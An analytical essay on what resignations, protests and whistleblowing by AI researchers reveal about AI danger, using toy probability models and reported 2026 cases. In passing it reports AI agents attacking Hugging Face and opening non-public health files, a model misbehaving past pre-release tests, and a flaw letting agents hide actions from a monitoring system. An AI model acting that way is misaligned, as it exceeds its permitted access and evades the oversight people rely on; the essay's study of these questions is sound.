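Coxon also holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and had told Mills so in September. On 9 November at Stanford, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him whether keeping them undermined his warnings. NDTV reports that Coxon agreed they were "blood money" and explained that he liked money. He conceded that his case about AI safety might be easier to make without a stake in OpenAI, and said he would donate the shares if he thought it would change anything. When Reich pressed him, Coxon suggested that Reich could stop asking, then agreed when Reich called that a dodge. Coxon has not disclosed how many shares he has or what they are worth.

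People on social media ridiculed him for it. A few days later he changed his mind and pledged the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, without naming any, according to The Standard, which carried his 19 November interview with the news agency AFP. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, also listed the pledge among that week's news.

Reich's question has two reasonable answers. The first is that Coxon's shares make his warnings about OpenAI more believable, because the warnings could lower the shares' value. This is true in principle, but his losses would probably be tiny. Suppose he holds $5 million in shares. If his warnings lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, he would lose $50,000, and if they lowered it by 0.01%, he would lose $500. His warnings spread very widely in September, and in November investors still reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion.

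His interest also depends on which company he is criticising. Outside Anthropic's headquarters he told AFP that "Anthropic should refuse to do RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI did not, OpenAI's shareholders might well gain. So his stake makes him more credible when he asks for all the companies to slow down, or for OpenAI to do so, and slightly less credible when he asks only Anthropic. (If the critics who call such warnings marketing are right, then even his attacks on OpenAI might be good for his shares.)

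Reich gives the second answer, that Coxon could have made a sacrifice and chose not to. That is true, at least until the pledge, but outsiders can learn less about his fear from that choice than it seems. In the earlier model, a researcher gives something up to avoid taking part in dangerous work. Coxon had already stopped doing the work, and OpenAI had already given him the shares for work he had finished. Giving them to somebody else would not slow OpenAI down, so someone who was terrified of AI but wanted the money could sensibly resign and keep them.

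The OpenAI shares Coxon kept affect how large his earlier sacrifice was. The Standard says they could be worth a small fortune if OpenAI goes public in 2027 as planned. The larger that fortune is, the less the Anthropic shares he gave up mattered to him. Someone with $500,000 who gives up $1 million in expected shares loses two thirds of what he would have had, while someone with $20 million loses about 5%. Coxon may be close to either position, and outsiders would learn more about his resignation from the size of his OpenAI holding than from anything he has said about it.

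The pledge doesn't settle this, because promised money may never be given. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the debut price, but the headline of Canelakes (2026) describes that promise as "Voluntary, revocable". Coxon's promise constrains him, since he would face more ridicule if he broke it, but he has named neither a recipient nor a date.

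Coxon may not have to wait for OpenAI's debut to give his shares away. *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (Field, 2025) reported that the company, after years of not letting staff donate their shares, had told current and former employees with eligible shares that they could. Confirmation from a named charity that it had received Coxon's shares would be much better evidence than the announcement. Even then, he would have given them up after two months of publicity and several days of mockery. The gift would show how much he was prepared to give up in November to be believed, or to be left alone, but it would be weak evidence of what he thought of the danger in September.

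### Where the others went

A researcher who can easily get an equally good job gives up very little money by resigning, however large her old salary was. Economists use the term "outside option" for the best position a person can have after leaving, and these options vary enormously among the best-known people who have left AI companies.

| Researcher | Money at stake when choosing | Position given up | What came next |
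|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, 2023 | Salary at the age of 75 | Senior scientist | Retired and warned about AI in public; won a Nobel Prize in 2024 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Vested shares, at least 85% of his family's wealth | Governance researcher | Founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Future pay and shares | Joint head of a team working on how to control superhuman AI | Joined Anthropic the same month |
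| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI, 2024 | Future pay and shares | Chief scientist | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI company |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Future pay and shares | Head of safeguards research | Said that he hoped to study poetry |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind, July 2026 | Future pay and shares | Alignment researcher | Has argued in public for a coordinated slowdown |
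| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | First Anthropic shares, due in two months | Researcher | Plans to work for a non-profit; may return to an AI company |

Leike's departure from OpenAI was widely reported as a protest, and he did write that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). But he then joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, to do similar work. He gave up little by moving, and outsiders can learn from it mostly about the difference between the two companies. Leike evidently thought that OpenAI was handling the danger worse than Anthropic. He can't have thought that building advanced AI was too dangerous for anyone to take part in, or he would not have joined another company that builds it. Anthropic's rise to a $1.5 trillion valuation may since have made him richer than OpenAI would have, but he could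 not have counted on that in May 2024, so it doesn't make his resignation any less sincere.

Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, doesn't clearly belong on lists of researchers who left over safety, though he often appears on them. His farewell message said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial. He didn't cite risk as his reason for leaving, so his departure was not a refusal in the sense used here, whatever he may have thought privately. He then started a company whose declared aim is to build superintelligence safely, and StationLM lists the chipmaker Nvidia among the company's investors. His rank at OpenAI also doesn't show how much he gave up, because stakes differed widely even among its most senior people. According to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, Greg Brockman, another founder, had a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $30 billion in 2026, while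 Altman, who runs the company, turned down shares in its early days and now regrets it.

Hinton gave up even less money relative to his wealth. Google had paid $44 million in 2013 for the small company he had founded with two of his students, one of them Sutskever, and when he left in 2023 he was past the age when most people retire. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. The size of his sacrifice was not a good reason to listen to him, but people had others, chiefly that he had helped to invent the methods behind modern AI.

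Sharma and Turner are harder to classify. Sharma led a research team at one of the most valuable companies in the world, said that the world was in "peril", and talked of turning to poetry, which would pay much less. But his letter was about several crises, and AI was only one of them. Turner, who had been at Google DeepMind for more than two years, objected to a Pentagon contract that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. (Google says that it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.) Turner's resignation is stronger evidence about how Google's models might be used than about whether anyone can control them.

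A researcher who leaves the industry also gives up any offers from rival companies. Altman claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making his staff sound sought after, and only a few people would get such offers. But Leike could still have accepted one after he resigned and continued the same kind of work, while someone who has sworn off building advanced AI could not accept one.

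The usual alternative is a job at a non-profit that studies AI safety, and those jobs may soon pay better. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant, and that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies' stock-market debuts. WFTV cites one blogger's rough estimate that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving to all causes. If even a small part of this reaches AI safety, researchers will be able to leave the companies with a smaller pay cut. More of them may then leave, and outsiders will learn less from each departure, because researchers whose evidence about the risk is fairly reassuring will also be able to afford to leave.

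A researcher might leave Anthropic so that she has nothing to gain from its share price. If she then joins a non-profit that relies on donations from Anthropic's staff, her salary depends on the share price again.

### Standing and influence

Outsiders cannot put a dollar figure on some losses. *Scoop*, Mills's article on Coxon, described a resignation post with over 115 million views, so in one sense his standing rose enormously. But he may have cared most about the opinion of a few hundred colleagues and friends in San Francisco, and some of the wider attention was ridicule. The Standard reports that by November the media attention had worn him down. He sometimes stared into space during the interview, though he said he felt fine and was more scared about the state of the world than about his own life.

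A researcher who resigns can lose one kind of standing and gain another, and outsiders see mainly the gain. To judge what she gave up, they should ask whose respect she wanted before she resigned. Resigning may help a scientist who hopes to be famous, but one who wants to stay in the same social circle may lose a great deal.

A researcher's influence inside the company is even harder to value, because it depends on what would have happened if she had stayed. Several of the people in the table had already lost much of their influence by the time they left, so they may have given up less than their seniority suggests. Sutskever lost his board seat after taking part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. According to NDTV, Turner had rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent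 DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative proposal, and he left because he thought Google's commitments were still not binding.

A famous researcher who resigns may not be giving up much power, because he may have found out that he had little left. Outsiders can still learn something about how Google makes decisions from Turner's failure. But a researcher who leaves because nobody listens to him may have no more evidence about the danger than he had a year earlier.

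### What happens to people who speak up

Refusing can also hurt a researcher's future employment. AI researchers have been refusing very publicly for only a few years, so the best figures come from other industries. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the employer and what followed.

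Speaking up harmed the whistleblower's career in 43–57% of the cases, helped it in 17–30%, and made little or no difference in 23–40%. These figures are ranges because some cases were too unclear to classify, and the lower end counts only the clear ones. Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of cases, most often by harassment, and in 20–30% the whistleblower unjustly lost their job.

If an AI researcher took these rates as her own odds and thought a ruined career would cost her $4 million, her expected loss from speaking up would be about $2 million, minus something for the chance that it helped her. Erin Brockovich, for example, exposed pollution by the energy company Pacific Gas and Electric, got $2.5 million from the settlement, and became a clean-water campaigner.

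She should not trust these odds very far. Harm in half of only 30 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Beri and Baker also point out that their lists contain only famous cases in which the whistleblower got the information out. That could bias the figure for career harm in either direction. Obscure whistleblowers may do worse because they miss out on the book deals and speaking fees that fame brings. They may also do better, since brutal retaliation can itself make a case famous.

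The people in the study differ from AI researchers too. Their average age was 45, and at least 77% first reported the wrongdoing while they still worked for the employer. Most reported something that had already gone wrong, such as fraud or a breach of safety rules. Coxon was 27, resigned before he spoke, and says he revealed no secrets. A company has less reason to punish him than to punish someone who has handed its documents to a regulator. But Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit and expect this to worsen the social consequences of speaking up. Social pressure had weighed against reporting in 47–77% of their cases.

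### When the company makes the choice

Employers fired many of those whistleblowers. Outsiders can easily confuse being fired with choosing to give up a job, as a dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 illustrates. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, gives both sides.

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, safety researchers at OpenAI, had been arguing that the company should keep its models' written reasoning visible to the people who monitor the models. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began to look for the source of the leak. Its investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at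 Redwood, to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

OpenAI says they broke clear policies for handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them "for raising safety concerns or speaking out". It says it had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for firing them.

The researchers dispute this, saying they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company and never got a written explanation of what they had supposedly mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal from which he had removed company secrets. Korbak calls disappearing messages basic good practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive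 message by mistake and reported it immediately. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak of confidential information to The Information.

The lost jobs are poor evidence about the danger of AI, whoever is right about why the three lost them. If OpenAI is right, the reason was how they handled information. If the researchers are right, it was that they pressed a safety concern, but they hadn't agreed beforehand to lose their jobs for it. Suppose one of them had a job worth $3 million to her and thought there was a 5% chance of losing it if she kept arguing. She then accepted an expected cost of $150,000, even though she went on to lose the whole $3 million. In the earlier example, researchers with reassuring evidence would also accept a cost that low.

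The firings may, however, have made it riskier for everyone else at OpenAI to speak up. Korbak says that his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. If he is right, an OpenAI employee who raises a concern in public now takes a larger risk than Korbak thought he was taking, and outsiders should give the warning more weight. They should also be less reassured when nobody there raises concerns.

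### Why a resignation works only once

Korbak, Balesni and Wang also lost the chance to resign in protest. A researcher who still has her job can decline projects, sign open letters and argue with her managers, some of them repeatedly, and still be able to resign later. Wang had signed a letter over the summer calling for an international effort to slow AI development, and she did not lose her access by doing so. A researcher who resigns loses access to the meetings, unreleased models and internal messages from which she would have learned whether things were getting worse, and she cannot resign again if they do.

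A careful researcher therefore has a reason to save her resignation for something serious. Like the loyal adviser's warning in the earlier example, a resignation over very alarming evidence should change outsiders' views more than one from a colleague who leaves at the first alarming sign. But the careful researcher may see several mildly alarming things and stay, and outsiders will hear nothing about them.

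Waiting also gives her shares time to vest. She gives up less money by resigning the week after a large batch vests than the week before, and outsiders can't tell whether she was waiting for better evidence or for the money.

Coxon told the audience at Stanford that going back to an AI company was "not completely out of the question". If a company did hire him, his first resignation would look like a smaller sacrifice in hindsight, although he can hardly have counted on being hired again when he accused two employers of gambling with people's lives. His return would also show that he is willing to work on AI under some conditions, so if he then left again, outsiders would have good reason to think that he had seen something new.

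## What do insiders know that protesters outside do not?

If Coxon did go back and leave again, outsiders would take him seriously for two reasons that are easy to confuse. He would have had access to things inside the company that they can't see, and he would have had the expertise to understand them. Many people have only one of the two.

A mechanic at a bus depot has both access and expertise, because she can inspect a bus's brakes and knows what worn ones look like. A mechanic across town knows just as much but has never been near this bus. The depot's night cleaner knows nothing about brakes, but he has mopped up fluid from under the same bus every evening this week. A passenger at the stop has neither access nor expertise, and can see only the timetable.

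| Person | Expertise | Access | Best placed to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher at an AI company | High | High, mostly for their own company and projects | Whether an unreleased model behaves in alarming ways |
| Academic expert | High | Low | Whether published evidence supports a company's claims |
| Non-technical employee | Low | Moderate to high | Whether the company follows its own procedures |
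| Lay protester | Low | Low | How much they care about the danger |

An assistant in a company's legal department may not understand a test for deception in AI models, but she can see that a manager approved a release on Monday and that the test results arrived on Thursday. Outsiders should believe her about the dates but give no special weight to her view on the chance of extinction. Most of the conference authors in the survey that Alexander cites can read a technical paper far better than she can, but they don't know that the manager approved the release before the results arrived.

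Inside knowledge also goes out of date much faster than expertise. Hinton left Google in 2023, so he has no inside knowledge of 2026 models unless someone shares it with him. Coxon's knowledge of Anthropic's systems stops in early September 2026. After a year or two outside the industry, a former insider is something like an academic expert with firsthand memories of the industry.

Access to one company doesn't give a researcher access to the others, either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a report in August on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Coxon was then at Anthropic and learned of the attack from that report, much as everyone else did. It shocked him, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, and he resigned days later. Part of his reason for resigning was therefore public, and an outsider who had already read the report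 and become more worried shouldn't count it again because it worried Coxon too. His resignation adds evidence only because he also knew Anthropic's systems, and that knowledge evidently didn't reassure him.

### What access shows

Companies use some of their most capable models internally, sometimes long before outsiders can try them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes a list of facts that companies should reveal about these models. The list is a fair guide to what an employee may know that a protester doesn't. It includes how far the internal models' abilities exceed those of public ones, whether they work for minutes or days without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors.

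An employee may also be the first to learn that a test doesn't work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what happened when some of the company's staff used a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had not caught, and OpenAI suspended access to it. Anyone who worked with the model before that date knew that a model could pass those tests and still misbehave, which bears on every other model that had passed them.

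Employees can know about an incident weeks before outsiders do. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, so an employee who heard about it in August knew between 10 and about 40 days before the government did. But if nobody at OpenAI knew until August, an employee who resigned in July can't have been reacting to the incident, even with access to the company's records.

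There may be many more such gaps between what insiders and outsiders know. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state alleges the attack on Hugging Face was only one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The allegation is unproven, and many of the incidents could be trivial. Some OpenAI employees presumably know whether it is true and how serious the incidents were.

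Insiders also hear what colleagues say to each other in private, such as the fear that Coxon claims executives voice. This kind of knowledge leaves the least trace. Remarks over lunch aren't logged the way a model's actions are, so people outside can usually learn of them only from someone who was there.

### The same sacrifice without the access

The model of the 100 companies, in which each researcher's evidence is right 80% of the time, can give a rough estimate of the difference. A lay protester outside each company could take the researcher's place in the model. Like the researcher, she would give up $10 million to oppose the work if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't. But she relies on news stories and conversations with friends, and her evidence is right only 55% of the time.

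The protesters' evidence looks alarming at 11 of the 20 high-risk companies and, by mistake, at 36 of the 80 low-risk ones. Only 11 of the 47 alarmed protesters are outside a high-risk company, so each should put the chance that her company is high-risk at 23%. Of the 53 reassured protesters, 9 are outside a high-risk company, so each should put that chance at 17%. Opposing the work is therefore worth about $2.3 million to an alarmed protester and $1.7 million to a reassured one.

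| | Researcher, right 80% of the time | Lay protester, right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a $2 million sacrifice | 4 | 1.2 |
| Outsider's estimate after the sacrifice | 50% | 23% |
| Outsider's estimate if there is no sacrifice | 5.9% | 17% |
| Prices at which only the alarmed act | $0.59 million to $5 million | $1.7 million to $2.3 million |

The researcher and the protester each lose $2 million, and both are sincere. The outsider whose estimate started at 20% should raise it to 50% in response to the researcher, but only to 23% in response to the protester. An academic expert whose evidence was right 65% of the time would raise it to 32%.

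The range of prices that would make alarmed and reassured protesters act differently has also nearly vanished, because the two believe almost the same thing, and nobody is there to set the price within that range. If protesting costs $1 million, all 100 protesters do it, and if it costs $3 million, none of them do.

Even 23% is too high, because it assumes that the protester knows something the outsider doesn't. If a legislator has read the same news stories as the protester, she has already taken them into account, and the protest should not change her estimate.

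### The hunger strikes

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing the most advanced models if the other major companies agreed to stop too. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week because of his health, while Reichstadter continued his for several weeks.

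Many people would refuse to go on a hunger strike even for a large sum of money, so the strikers' willingness to do it is excellent evidence that they believed what they said. But it is poor evidence of whether they were right, because none of them had access to the companies' unreleased AI systems or internal records. Trazzi had worked on AI safety before, so he knew more about the subject than the lay protester in the model.

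Someone less alarmed might also have gone on hunger strike. Reichstadter had climbed a bridge in Washington in 2022 to protest against the Supreme Court's decision on abortion, so he was evidently prepared to give up a lot for a cause. If opposing a real danger were worth $100 million to him instead of $10 million, and his evidence were right 55% of the time, he would strike at any cost below about $17 million, whatever he had read. Outsiders could then learn from the strike how much he cared, but not how alarming his evidence was.

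Suppose 10,000 people in a legislator's district each give up a day's pay of $200 to march against an AI company. Together they have lost $2 million, the same as the researcher in the table. If they have all read the same few articles, the legislator learns hardly anything about the models from their march, but she does learn that many voters care enough about the issue to lose money over it. A poll can't easily show this, because people can tell a pollster they are worried without giving anything up. The marchers also have a say in how much danger is acceptable. A researcher may know better than they do whether the risk is 1% or 10%, but she has no special knowledge of whether they should have to live with it.

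### Why insiders do not simply show their evidence

An alarmed researcher who published the test results that alarmed her might not need to give up anything. People could look at the results.

Economists have a well-known reason to expect companies to disclose evidence voluntarily. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that when a seller can prove how good a product is, buyers should read silence as bad news. Suppose ten companies have safety scores from 1 to 10, and each can publish its true score but can't forge one. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume the average, 5.5, so the companies with 6 or more publish to show they are better. The average of those still silent is now 3, so the companies with 4 and 5 publish. The average then falls to 2, so the company with 3 publishes, followed by the company with 2. Only the worst company stays silent, and everyone can work out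 its score.

This reasoning makes an AI company that withholds its test results look terrible only if everyone knows the company has results and publishing them has no drawbacks. But publishing does have drawbacks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues add that a detailed account of a company's safeguards could help a misaligned model (one with aims its developers didn't intend) evade them. They also mention a less flattering reason for withholding information, which is that a company may attract regulators' attention if it admits how little its staff supervise its models.

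Outsiders can't tell these reasons for silence apart, so the argument fails. Suppose 80 of 100 companies are low-risk and have proof of it. If they can all publish their proof, outsiders can be certain that the 20 silent companies are high-risk. Now suppose 40% of the low-risk companies have a legitimate reason to keep their proof secret. Then 32 low-risk companies are silent along with the 20 high-risk ones, and a silent company has a 38% chance of being high-risk. If 90% have such a reason, the chance falls to 22%, barely above the 20% for all companies, so high-risk companies benefit when their competitors have good reasons for secrecy.

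Individual researchers, by contrast, would like to publish alarming evidence. If all 100 were free to share what they had, the 32 with alarming evidence would do so, and an outsider could take the silence of the other 68 as reassurance and lower the risk estimate for their companies from 20% to 5.9%. But employees sign confidentiality agreements, which trade-secret law reinforces. If all 100 comply, the outsider's estimate stays at 20% for every company. Confidentiality therefore suppresses warnings and also prevents outsiders from treating silence as reassurance.

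A voter can't make sense of a hundred thousand lines of an agent's log, and has to find an expert to read them and then decide whether to trust that expert. Much of what frightens insiders isn't in any document, so it isn't clear which file Coxon could have leaked to prove that his colleagues were scared.

### Protecting people who speak

Laws that protect whistleblowers are meant to reduce some of this secrecy. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes whistleblowing as a counterweight to trade secrecy. She writes about software that discriminates, which poses much the same problem because the company owns the code and the people it harms can't inspect it. One of her examples is Christopher Wylie, formerly of Cambridge Analytica, a firm that harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising. He risked being sued for breaking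 his non-disclosure agreements, and his account set off a series of federal inquiries. Once investigators can demand records, what the whistleblower gave up matters much less as evidence.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended clear whistleblower protections because they can reveal information that developers choose not to disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger.

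Protecting researchers who speak up can make their complaints less informative. If protection cuts the cost of speaking up from $3 million to $300,000, all 100 researchers in the model speak up and the outsider's estimate returns to 20%. So a protected complaint that nobody can check deserves less weight than a resignation.

But if researchers complain to an official who can demand the logs, the 32 can show her alarming evidence and the 68 can't, so she reaches 50% at a tenth of the cost of a resignation. She may also combine the researcher's evidence with other people's. If that makes her right 95% of the time, an alarming result should raise her estimate to 83%. A resignation can't raise outsiders' estimates above the researcher's own 50%.

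This seems to me a strong case for protection as far as it reaches, but it doesn't reach very far.

SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so the assistant in the legal department may fall outside it. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not posts on X, so the public may hear nothing until an official acts. It would have given little protection to Coxon, who was mainly warning about systems that didn't exist yet.

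Protection also changes how outsiders should read a vague resignation. If a researcher could have taken proof of a specific danger to the attorney general at little risk to herself, but resigned with a general warning instead, she probably had no such proof, unless she also made a report and kept quiet about it. Her warning may still be right, but outsiders should treat it as a judgement about where AI is going, not as evidence that she has seen a specific danger.

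### Letting outsiders in

Companies can also give access to outside experts. This happened several times in 2026, mostly with METR and Redwood Research, and it gave a few people a view of the companies that only employees had before.

Such people can check what a company has left out. Anthropic let METR read the full version of its report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and METR (2026) assessed the scope of the cuts in the public version and the reasons given for them. Similarly, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that it omits nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. This partly repairs Grossman and Milgrom's argument, because readers who can't see the missing material have heard from someone who has seen it.

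Outside experts also find flaws. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test the system that monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified this. The public heard about the review on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended, and got a broad summary, while OpenAI got a 61-page report. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to independently disclose any redactions. Readers of that summary are therefore worse off than readers of METR's earlier reports, because they can't tell whether anything was removed.

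Outside investigators also have less time than employees. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, two from METR and Greenblatt from Redwood, had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An employee who has spent two years with the same systems has had about 500 working days. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt described as often wrong or overconfident.

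The terms improved at Anthropic in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Only METR has terms this good. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

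Altman also promised employee-level access at OpenAI in September. In November the company announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which critics thought were much narrower than what he had promised. METR will examine a single large training run. Transluce has six weeks and, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, can't tell the public its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the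 arrangements.

Evaluators have no shares to lose, but they can lose access, because the companies choose who comes in. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. (Anthropic says this doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI says it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.) An evaluator who wants to be invited back has some reason to be gentle, and to the extent that she is, outsiders should read her reports as they would read the loyal adviser's warnings and silences. METR, which announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, can probably be harsher than most, but its donors can't restore its access to a company that has excluded it.

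Private conversations remain the hardest thing for evaluators to report. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. An employee who is afraid of her managers probably won't use this channel, particularly after that autumn's firings, so a former employee may still be the only person who can tell the public what people there really think. Apollo did keep the right to say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, which lets readers draw their own conclusions.

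## Does a refusal reveal danger, or only the person's beliefs and values?

A former employee may accurately report that she and her colleagues are frightened of AI, but their fears may still be mistaken. Suppose two bus drivers each give up a week's wages rather than drive the same bus. One smelt burning when he braked yesterday, and the other dreamt last night that the bus would crash. Both are sincere, but only the first driver's refusal gives passengers a reason to avoid the bus.

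Proof that a researcher is sincere is more informative about danger when she has good evidence. In the model of the 100 companies, researchers' evidence is right 80% of the time, and half of them would give a warning whatever they knew if it required no sacrifice. Such a warning raised an outsider's estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to only 27%, while a sacrifice that only alarmed researchers would make raised it to 50%. If the evidence is right only 55% of the time, the warning raises the estimate to 21% and the sacrifice raises it to 23%. The sacrifice therefore adds 23 percentage points over the warning when the researcher is well informed, but only about two when she isn't.

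### Leaving for other reasons

Many researchers leave AI companies for reasons unrelated to danger. David Silver left Google DeepMind to found his own AI company, according to *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026). Noam Shazeer seems to have left Google the first time because he thought it was too cautious, so it would be a mistake to read his departure as a warning. A June report in Fortune (2026) describes an anonymous memo, reportedly his, that criticised the company as too bureaucratic, slow and risk-averse to succeed in AI.

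Outsiders often can't tell which reason led a researcher to leave. On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up his title as DeepMind's chief executive, and moments later Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several other senior researchers announced that they were leaving. An August Fortune newsletter (2026) mentions delayed models, earlier departures and an internal fight over defence contracts. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, also mentions exhaustion.

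In 2018, Dean signed a pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. He left 100 days after news broke of the Pentagon contract over which Alex Turner resigned. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) praises Dean for honouring the pledge. But as Turner acknowledges, no public information ties Dean's exit to the contract, so outsiders can only guess whether it was a refusal.

Even a researcher who names a risk may be objecting to how people will use AI rather than to anything she has learned about whether they can control it. Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* covers Caitlin Kalinowski, who left OpenAI amid its deal with the Pentagon. In her statement, she expressed deep respect for Altman and pride in what they had built. Someone can think a company's AI works very well and still not want to contribute to its use in war.

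People also differ in how much risk they will accept. Two researchers can agree that the chance of catastrophe is 2%, and one may resign over it while the other keeps working. An outsider who took the resignation as a sign that the risk was above 2% would be misreading both of them.

Grievances are harder to interpret, because a person with a grievance can also have good evidence. A mechanic whose boss has just refused her a raise may report brakes that really are worn but that she would otherwise have let pass. Burnout can also be relevant to risk, since exhausted people may test models carelessly.

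Outsiders need to judge whether a researcher would have stayed if her evidence had been reassuring. They don't need to identify a single motive for her leaving, and she may not have one. Even a tired researcher with a better offer might have stayed if a test result hadn't alarmed her.

### Counting the unconditional objectors

An unconditional objector would have left whatever the evidence showed. To see how much such people matter, suppose there are 1,000 companies instead of 100, so that the counts stay whole numbers. Suppose also that refusing costs $3 million, so the other researchers refuse only if their evidence is alarming.

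| Unconditional objectors | Refusals at the 200 high-risk companies | Refusals at the 800 low-risk companies | Outsider's estimate after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 10% | 164 | 224 | 42% |
| 25% | 170 | 320 | 35% |
| 50% | 180 | 480 | 27% |

When 10% of researchers are unconditional objectors, they account for 100 of the 388 refusals, or about a quarter. If an outsider could identify them, her estimate of the risk would stay at 20% after one of them refused and rise to 50% after anyone else did. Because she can't, a refusal raises her estimate to 42%. When half of all researchers are unconditional objectors, they account for three quarters of the refusals.

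Outsiders don't know the real share, but it may be higher at companies that recruit people who already worry about AI. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, believes the company selects for altruistic employees. Zarkesh (2026) writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic was founded on the premise that the people who develop human-level AI should understand its risks deeply and be willing to take costly action to avoid them. A company that hires on that basis should expect some of its staff to take such action.

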